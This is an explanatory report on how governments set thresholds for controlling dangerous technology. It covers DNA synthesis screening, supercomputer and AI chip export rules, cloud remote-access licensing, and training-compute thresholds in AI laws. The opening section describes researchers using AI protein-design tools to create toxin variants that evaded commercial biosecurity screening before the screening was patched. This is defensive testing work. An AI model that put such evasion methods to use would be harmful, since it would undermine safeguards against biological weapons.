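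A weakness of sequence-based screening is that proteins with different sequences can have a similar shape and may do the same thing. AI protein design tools can propose many such variants, and Horvitz notes in *The Paraphrase Project* that screening methods were not necessarily designed to detect engineered sequences.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested commercial screening systems in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. According to heise online's *Study*, they used open-source AI to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and submitted them to four of these systems. Thousands of variants passed undetected. In an early trial with variants of a single toxin, nearly all passed, The Tech (2025) reports.

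The researchers then worked with the software's developers on a fix. According to Donlon, the updated tools caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. The two trials used different sets of sequences, so their figures are not exactly comparable. The variants were also computer predictions, and it is unclear how many would work as real proteins.

A later study checked this by making harmless proteins in the laboratory. It suggested that current design tools may not be able to change a protein's sequence enough to evade the updated software while preserving the protein's function. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) then tested the updated systems on shorter pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two of the four systems performed well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed many dangerous pieces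 and the other raised too many false alarms. Newer versions of both did better.

The fix was much faster than a treaty amendment because providers could change their software without a vote by governments. But the improved software still checks for resemblance to something already known, so it would miss a working protein that resembled nothing in the database. Wittmann and colleagues expect the software to become less effective as design tools improve.

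Function-based screening would instead assess a sequence by what it does, whether or not it resembles a listed one. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes developing this screening first for toxins, which are the easiest case, and later for the more complicated ways pathogens cause disease. It argues that this is feasible because biological and physical requirements limit which proteins can work.

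The difference resembles the one between the Convention's schedules and Article II. Two providers can check a list quickly and get the same answer, but the list covers only dangers that somebody has already identified. A definition based on function covers new dangers, but whoever applies it has to predict what an unfamiliar item will do. Someone applying Article II can use evidence of the holder's purpose, while a screening program has only the sequence and perhaps some information about the customer.

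Function-based screening isn't ready to replace the lists. Wittmann and colleagues say that developers have begun work on it, but that no provider can yet use it on live orders. They do not know whether a short sequence alone contains enough information to predict a dangerous function. A reliable judgement would probably also require information about the customer and their other orders.

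## Performance thresholds for computers and AI chips

The United States controlled computers by a single performance figure decades before it controlled AI chips that way. Officials had to raise the figure so often that they eventually replaced the formula behind it. The AI chip rules have also changed repeatedly since 2022, and the latest version depends partly on who uses the chips.

### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

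At first governments controlled supercomputers by name. In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate exports of about ten of the most powerful machines. They did not publish the terms, and manufacturers came to see the licensing decisions as arbitrary. In 1991 the two governments replaced the names with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart explain in *Building on the Basics* (1995) that the MTOPS formula used only a computer's hardware, mainly processor speed and the length of the numbers the processors handled. It ignored software, so an exporter could rate very different machines in the same way.

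The threshold then rose repeatedly. In 1996, the government sorted countries into four tiers (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006). Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, where officials saw some risk that buyers would divert computers to weapons work. Some of the increases below took effect months after the dates shown.

| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Scope |
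|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | US–Japan definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Same definition |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military | Tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military | Tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers | Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3, all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3, all buyers |
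| January 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3, all buyers |

The threshold for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many exceeded the level that had required a licence for China in 1996. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them instead.

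The performance threshold also depended on honest information about the buyer. Russia reportedly evaded the licence requirement to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, after the United States had refused several sales for nuclear work. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre. In another case, a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a weapons research institute run by the Chinese army. The computer went back to the United States in 1997.

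### A floor and a ceiling

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart wanted to replace bargaining between industry and government with a method that others could repeat. They started from three premises: some important military problems require powerful computers, some countries of concern can use the results, and governments can control the machines. Without the first two there is no reason for a control, and without the third a control cannot work.

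The third premise sets a minimum for the threshold. Governments cannot control a computer that many companies make in large numbers, sell through many dealers and ship in small boxes. They also cannot deny a country a machine it already makes. The minimum is therefore the performance of the most powerful uncontrollable computer or the most powerful computer available in the countries of concern, whichever is higher.

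The ceiling comes from the first premise. For each military task, Goodman and colleagues asked practitioners for the smallest computer that could do it usefully. The answer often depended on speed, since a machine that takes a week to break a code is of little use if the message matters only for a day. The ceiling is the lowest of these minimums that lies above the floor, because a higher threshold would remove controls on computers powerful enough for that task.

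In mid-1995 they put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research tasks began at about 7,000, and a group of operational tasks, such as detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. A threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 therefore met all three premises. But they expected the floor to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade, so they recommended a review at least every twelve months.

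Once the floor passes the requirement for one task, controls can no longer keep suitable hardware from a country that wants to carry out that task, and the ceiling moves up to the requirement for the next one. No valid threshold is left when the floor has passed the requirements of every task that matters. The same happens if manufacturers start building the most powerful computers from ordinary parts, because this leaves hardly any gap between the computers governments can control and those they cannot.

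The floor depends partly on judgement, and critics thought the estimate was too high. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the study lacked evidence that these computers were uncontrollable. In related testimony, the GAO concluded that tier 3 countries could not freely obtain computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. The government had relied on the study for its 1996 decision, and its 7,000 MTOPS threshold for civilian buyers matched the study's ceiling.

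Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise in 1998, this time with Patrick Homer. Their *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker. High-performance computers had plenty of military applications, but it was becoming hard to find any that were extremely important, within reach of a country of concern, and impossible without a computer whose export could be controlled.

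### Clusters of ordinary computers

A buyer could also get round the threshold by joining many uncontrolled computers together. The GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had used readily available parts to build clusters that performed at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, when the licence threshold for tier 3 countries was 28,000. One cluster was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, said that the necessary expertise was available worldwide.

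Clusters were imperfect substitutes. The Los Alamos officials said clusters were harder to run than to build, because without the manufacturer's software the operators had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. But a government laboratory with enough staff could tolerate this.

MTOPS was a flawed measure even for single machines. It depended heavily on the processor's clock speed and did not reflect how quickly data moved between the processor and memory. In 1997, a group of officials, academics and industry representatives found that a computer's actual performance could differ from its MTOPS rating by a factor of two.

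The GAO also criticised how the government chose its thresholds. Officials set the August 2000 figure just above the 26,000 MTOPS of an eight-processor computer that manufacturers expected to sell widely in early 2001. This choice followed the floor but largely ignored the ceiling. The president's report to Congress covered 22 military applications, although an earlier government-sponsored study had listed 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Some of these could probably have run on less powerful machines, because the study recorded the computers people used and not the minimum they needed. Even so, a threshold that follows only the floor can remain enforceable long after it stops protecting anything important.

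The same dispute arose again when the threshold rose to 190,000 in 2002. The administration cited new 32-processor computers and clustering, but the GAO found that it had not adequately justified the increase, according to IT World Canada's *GAO*.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

In April 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance, which the Wassenaar Arrangement had adopted the previous December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula treated cheap, mass-produced systems as equivalent to specialised supercomputers that mattered more for national security. The new one counts only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long, which are common in scientific simulation:

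APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is each processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The result is measured in weighted teraflops (WT), and the first licence threshold was 0.75 WT.

The Bureau's guide for exporters, *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), shows how the formula treats clusters. Its example processor runs at 2.6 billion cycles a second and completes two operations per cycle, or 0.0052 trillion operations per second. With the 0.3 weight, each processor contributes 0.00156 WT. A Cray supercomputer with 1,024 of these processors on a purpose-built network is rated at 1.6 WT and needs a licence. If a buyer instead connects 256 four-processor servers through an ordinary network, the cluster also has 1,024 processors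 but gets the rating of a single server, 0.00624 WT.

The Bureau acknowledged that China already had clusters among the world's 500 fastest computers and chose to focus on specialised machines that it could still control. The new formula was easier to calculate and tracked the items of concern better, but it left clusters almost entirely uncontrolled.

The threshold for computers still needed updating after 2006. It rose again in 2011, and in 2023 it went from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops (WT), according to BakerHostetler's *US Department of Commerce Updates the Commerce Control List*. The 2023 threshold is 93 times the 2006 figure. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) also raised a separate threshold for related software and technology from 15 to 24 WT, because buyers could now link up to eight processors without extra hardware.

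### The first AI chip thresholds

Adjusted Peak Performance was unsuitable for AI chips. Developers usually train AI models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and the formula gives a chip that cannot do 64-bit calculations a score of zero, however fast it is.

In October 2022 the Bureau therefore introduced a control on chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score was the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. The data-transfer condition made sense because developers split the training of large models across thousands of chips, which have to wait for each other if their connections are slow.

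Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers modified versions that met one condition but not the other. The A800 had the same processing performance as the controlled A100 but transferred data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The H800 was a similarly modified version of the newer H100. These chips were still useful for training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

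### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the data-transfer condition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) used two new measures:

Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second, in trillions. Data sheets usually count each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. An exporter can therefore normally multiply the advertised operations per second by the bit length. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Manufacturers often advertise a higher speed for data that contain many zeros, but the exporter must use the figure for ordinary data. The die is the piece of silicon that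 holds the circuits, and only the area made with advanced transistors counts.

The main control covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if their performance density is 5.92 or more. Somewhat lighter rules apply to a second group, with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The density conditions make it harder for a buyer to replace one large controlled chip with several small, efficient ones.

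Nvidia's published specifications and the reported die sizes give these results:

| Chip | Peak rate and bit length | TPP | Die area | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion at 16 bits | 4,992 | 826 mm² | 6.0 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 312 trillion at 16 bits | 4,992 | 826 mm² | 6.0 | Not covered | Covered |
| H100 | 1,979 trillion at 8 bits | 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | Covered | Covered |
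| H20 | 296 trillion at 8 bits | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | Not covered | Not covered |

The A800 and A100 have identical scores because slowing the connections between chips doesn't change the TPP. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule, and it falls just outside both conditions for the second group. Its TPP is 32 points below 2,400, and its density is below the 3.2 threshold for chips with a lower TPP.

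The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's processing performance, but it can move data to and from its memory faster. Memory speed matters a lot for running a trained language model, because the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly to produce text. TPP therefore reflected the H20's weakness in training much better than its usefulness for running models.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China. The requirement also applied to other chips with the same memory bandwidth, connection speed or combination of the two. Notifying Nvidia directly let officials cover the H20 without first rewriting the published thresholds. That summer the government changed its mind and said it would grant licences for the chip.

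### The January 2026 review policy

In January 2026 the Bureau relaxed its policy on exporting some much faster chips to China. It had refused licences by default, but it now considers applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies because it has the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's B200 does not qualify because its TPP is about 36,000.

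The 4,800 threshold still determines whether the exporter needs a licence, while the 21,000 threshold affects its chances of getting one. Because the higher threshold is more than four times the lower, regulators may now approve exports of many chips that they would almost certainly have refused before.

The policy also has conditions that a chip's performance alone cannot satisfy. An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chip's performance, and the exporter must show that the sale will not cause a shortage for American customers. Unlike the chip thresholds, the policy also limits quantity. Exports of a product to China, measured by total TPP, may not exceed half the amount sold for use in the United States.

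### Smuggling and Chinese substitutes

Smugglers can send controlled chips to China without modifying them. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had shut down a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can observe the trade directly. A better performance formula would not prevent this smuggling, because the chips were already well above the threshold.

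Chinese companies also make their own AI chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated in April 2025 that the system had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system but used about four times as much electricity. Like the clusters of the 1990s, it makes up for weaker parts by using more of them. In September 2025 Huawei announced a successor to the 910C, the Ascend 950, for release in 2026. Its stated speed of 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits gives a TPP of 8,000, about half that of the H200.

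Under Goodman and colleagues' method, these chips put the floor above 4,800, because China can make chips that exceed that figure. But a military task in 1995 might have needed one powerful computer, while training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. As long as Chinese production is limited, the control can reduce the total computing power available in China, even though it can't deny China chips of a particular speed. The ceiling is harder to estimate, since nobody has established how much computing power a dangerous AI capability requires.

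A Chinese company can also design a chip and have a foreign factory make it. American rules presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Bureau narrowed the ways to overcome this presumption in November 2026, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

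### Licences for remote access

A company can rent time on a chip in another country and use it over the internet. In 2009 the US Bureau of Industry and Security advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore lawfully rent chips in Malaysia that an exporter could not have shipped to China without a licence.

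*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, closes much of this gap. It took effect on 19 November 2026, but the Bureau may revise it after receiving comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. The rule requires a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to give "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Bureau will consider applications case by case.

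Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold, as do 334 of the faster B200s. The total covers a single data centre or several that are networked to share work and data as a unified whole. Without the provision on networked sites, an operator could divide the chips among several buildings and keep each below the threshold.

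The threshold, like any count of chips, limits the rate of computation but not the total. Running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 757 H200s would complete about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. A customer might also rent chips from several unconnected operators, though training one model across them would be difficult.

The duty continues after the chips arrive. If a data centre later begins to supply significant computing power to a covered company, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already doing so must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster call some of the Bureau's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable.

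Operators cannot avoid the rule by putting the chips into foreign-made equipment. American export controls often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but that exemption does not apply here when someone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or posts for a social media feed. The Bureau reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption covers a large and ordinary use of AI chips, but the same hardware can also train a language model. An operator that rents out whole machines may not be able to tell whether a customer is running a recommender system or training a language model, so the exemption depends heavily on contracts, monitoring and the customer's honesty.

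### Five more countries

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Bureau of Industry and Security sees an unacceptable risk that buyers there will divert them. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

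This requirement is separate from the remote-access control. An exporter needs a licence to send even a single covered chip to a Malaysian company, whoever will use it. For exports to a country without this requirement, such as Japan, the need for a licence depends on the number of chips and the identity of the customer.

The same rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its control on model weights. The Bureau had never enforced the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing system for chips. The new approach covers fewer destinations but requires data centres to know much more about their customers.

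### One data centre and four customers

A hypothetical Japanese operator orders 2,000 H200s. Each exceeds the control threshold of 4,800 TPP, but their destination alone does not create a licence requirement. The operator plans to rent 1,000 of them, with a combined TPP of 15.8 million, to one customer.

The exporter needs no licence under the remote-access rule if the customer is a German carmaker with no Chinese parent, but does need one if the customer is the Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer, because the parent is Chinese and the 1,000 chips together exceed 12 million TPP. The subsidiary could rent 500 chips without triggering the requirement, since their total is only 7.9 million TPP. An online retailer with a Chinese parent could use all 1,000 without triggering it if it ran only its product recommendations on them.

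The chips and the building are the same in every case. Performance determines which chips the rule covers and how many count as significant, while the need for a licence depends on who owns the customer and what the customer wants the chips for. In that respect the remote-access rule works partly like a catch-all control, although it applies only to listed chips above a stated quantity.

The rule therefore shares the legal uncertainty of catch-all controls, even though exporters can agree on a chip's TPP. It requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate direct and indirect ownership, which is harder than reading a data sheet. But a chip designer can no longer avoid the whole control by reducing one specification, as Nvidia did with the A800.

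## Training compute thresholds for AI models

Chip controls limit how fast a developer can compute. Several other rules apply to the model itself if its training took more than a set number of operations. Nearly all are domestic laws that require developers to report, test or publish something. Only one was an export control, and the US government never enforced it.

| Rule | Covers models trained with more than | Main consequence | Status in December 2026 |
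|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Published safety information, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Published safety information, incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
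| US AI Diffusion Rule | 10^26 operations, closed weights only | Export licence | Never enforced; rescinded in November 2026 |

An Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10,000 of them would take more than five weeks to reach the EU threshold and about a year to reach the US threshold.

### Reporting duties in Europe and the United States

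The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. As Heim and Koessler explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on.

Because this is only a presumption, a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo 2025), a model can be classified as posing systemic risk regardless of its compute if evaluations demonstrate "high impact capabilities" or the Commission decides that it has them. The Act's criteria for such a decision include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users.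 A developer that stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore cannot be certain of avoiding the duties.

The American order of October 2023 set its general threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Developers had to tell the government about current or planned training above that threshold, describe how they protected the weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but state legislatures have since adopted the same figure.

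New York's RAISE Act, which follows California's SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk management. The text that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January covers a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. California normally allows 15 days, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*.

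New York adds duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities and what they do if it does. Developers therefore come under the law because of the compute they use, but the safeguards depend on capability thresholds that the large developers define themselves.

New York's legislators had earlier passed a stricter version. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also added a cost test to the 10^26 threshold, so a model counted only if its computing cost more than $100 million. The replacement text has neither the prohibition nor the cost test.

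Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, which starts in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that New York opened its portal in November 2026 and that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed successor would go further, requiring independent audits and possibly limiting the computing resources that developers use.

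These laws do not require a licence to send a model abroad. Once it had published the report, a developer in New York could sell the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to a foreign customer without official approval of the buyer. The Act also counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deployment, so a developer that publishes its weights has to file the same report as one that keeps them private. The export control, by contrast, exempted published weights.

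### The licence requirement for closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, covering the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporting these weights to any destination required a licence. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries could receive weights without a licence if they stored them in a secure facility outside the arms-embargoed countries. Officials would review licence applications for all other companies with a presumption of denial.

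The rule also required a licence for weights produced abroad on controlled American chips, according to the text reproduced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes a new red flag for cloud companies that train an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and then hand over the weights. But approved data centres could still let customers use a model over the internet, because the customers would receive answers and not the weights.

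If a company trained a published model further and kept the result private, the rule controlled the new version only if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher. Suppose the published model had taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If the company added 3 × 10^25, the total would be 1.5 × 10^26 and the limit 3.75 × 10^25, so the new version would not be controlled. If it added 5 × 10^25, it would exceed the new limit of 4.25 × 10^25, and the weights would need a licence.

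Approved data centres outside the partner countries could fine-tune a controlled model but not train one from scratch. The extra operations were limited to 25 percent of those used to train the original model, whereas the rule for published models set the limit at 25 percent of the total, including the extra operations. For the same 1.2 × 10^26 model, the first limit allowed 3 × 10^25 extra operations and the second allowed 4 × 10^25.

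Published weights were exempt. The U.S. Department of Commerce text specified that the data centre conditions did not "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights". Oddly, a developer would have needed permission to send its weights to one hospital in Brazil, but not to publish them worldwide. The Australia Group's control on synthesizer software has a similar exemption.

The drafters also tried to avoid controlling models no better than those already available for free. A closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than the minimum needed to match the most advanced open-weight model. This is a foreign availability test that updates automatically, which few control lists have. If the best open model had needed at least 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models below that level would have been exempt without any amendment.

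The floor was flawed, however, because it was set in operations rather than performance. Suppose the best open model was trained efficiently with only 2 × 10^25 operations, and a less skilful developer used 1.2 × 10^26 to train a closed model that performs worse. The closed model would have needed a licence because it exceeded both the floor and the main threshold, even though anyone could download a better model. More efficient open models would therefore have made the control less useful without exempting any more models from it. To apply the floor, an exporter would also have had to decide when two models perform equally well, which is the kind of judgement a compute threshold is supposed to avoid.

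The threshold was also a poor match for the stated danger. The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the example of a model that is trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences and helps non-experts produce weapons. Training such specialised models takes a small fraction of 10^26 operations.

Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster recount. The entry stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the rule on remote access removed it in November 2026. According to Perkins Coie, the threshold was about twice the compute of the most advanced models in January 2025, so no existing model needed a licence at first. There is therefore no record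 of how exporters would have handled the floor or the fine-tuning rule.

### Estimating a model's training compute

Developers can estimate training compute before they start, using a short formula:

C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training data. For each token, the chips perform roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

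Two models from 2024 fall on opposite sides of the EU line. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

DeepSeek-V3 saw nearly as much data, 14.8 trillion tokens, but uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

Both results match the developers' figures that *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites. DeepSeek-V3 is below the EU threshold by a factor of three. But using its total of 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6 × 10^25, well above the threshold. The lower estimate is correct because the formula counts operations, and idle parameters take part in none. An exporter would need to know this to apply a law that specifies only "training compute".

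Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved. *Thomson* (2026) applies this method, which the EU accepts, to Thomson-1.0-Large. Training the model took about 88,000 chip-hours on Nvidia B200s, each with a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second. At peak speed, the chips would have completed 7.1 × 10^23 operations. The developers estimate that the real total was 4.6 × 10^23, less than a twentieth of the EU threshold.

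Chip-hours multiplied by peak speed gives the maximum number of operations the chips could have performed in training. If that maximum is below the threshold, a regulator doesn't need to know how efficiently the chips ran. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, which at peak 8-bit speed allows 2 × 10^25 operations. An official applying a threshold of 10^25 would therefore have had to ask about efficiency.

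The figure for Thomson may leave out the compute that an earlier developer used to train the original model. Thomson's full title describes "continual learning" of frontier models, which means further training of models that have already been trained, and the estimate may cover only that further training. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set the equivalent threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

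Governments mostly have to accept the compute figures that developers report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check these figures. Records from cloud companies could help verify large training runs on rented chips, but they do not cover a developer's own data centre.

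### How many models cross each line

By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Proposals to raise the EU threshold respond to this growth. Ansari cites one from Erben and colleagues, who recommend moving it to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. The Commission can amend the threshold, but the Act contains no formula for doing so.

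Raising the threshold would exclude some models that perform about as well as those it still covers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* cites an Epoch AI estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 as its leading model. If that is right, GPT-5 was above the EU threshold but below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. Epoch AI put Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than seven times as much. Neither company published its own figure. The two models performed at similar levels on many public benchmarks. On these estimates, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered only Grok 4, although a regulator concerned about capabilities would have wanted to examine both.

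### The compute needed for a given ability

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of five to fourteen months. If one developer first reached some level of performance with 10^26 operations, another could reach it three years later with 1.7 × 10^25 at a fourteen-month halving time, 4.4 × 10^24 at eight months, or 7 × 10^23 at five months. Only in the fourteen-month case would the later model still be above the EU threshold of 10^25.

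Comparing two real models gives a similar rate. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, took less than a sixth as many operations and scored slightly higher on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. That corresponds to the compute needed for a similar score halving in just under eight months. The comparison is rough because one test is a narrow measure and DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from the output of another DeepSeek model, whose compute is not included in its total.

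Meanwhile, developers have kept using more compute for their largest models. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year while giving less assurance about those below it. It isn't obvious whether to raise or lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler see a reason to lower it, because more efficient training lets smaller runs achieve a given ability. They also see reasons to raise it, if models just above it turn out to be harmless or if cheaper computing brings small companies under rules written for large ones.

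### Dangerous abilities

Most of the evidence for compute as a proxy concerns general performance, such as prediction error and scores on broad tests. Dangerous abilities are narrower, and depend on a model's training data as well as on how long it was trained. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained language models of the same size with and without documents on hazardous biology. The models trained without them performed about as well on unrelated tasks but knew much less about hazardous biology, a difference that a compute threshold would not have detected.

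Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy for risks of large-scale societal harm". They claim that a model trained with more compute is more likely to have dangerous abilities and that more people will probably rely on it, so its failure could do more harm. Officials can therefore use compute to decide which models to examine first, but not to determine whether a particular model can help someone make a weapon.

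Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that training compute fails altogether as a proxy for danger in military uses of AI. They report that Ukrainian forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on devices with roughly a fourteenth of the power of an Nvidia data-centre chip. A dataset also exists for training a model to recognise radar and missile equipment on US and allied warships. None of this needs frontier compute. The examples show that a compute threshold cannot serve as a general definition of dangerous AI, though the laws in force do not use it as one. The RAISE Act, for instance, addresses catastrophic risks from general-purpose models. Drone targeting software would need its own entry on a different control list.

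### Small biological models

The 2023 order was the only one of these rules to account for specialised models needing less compute. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, it set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold.

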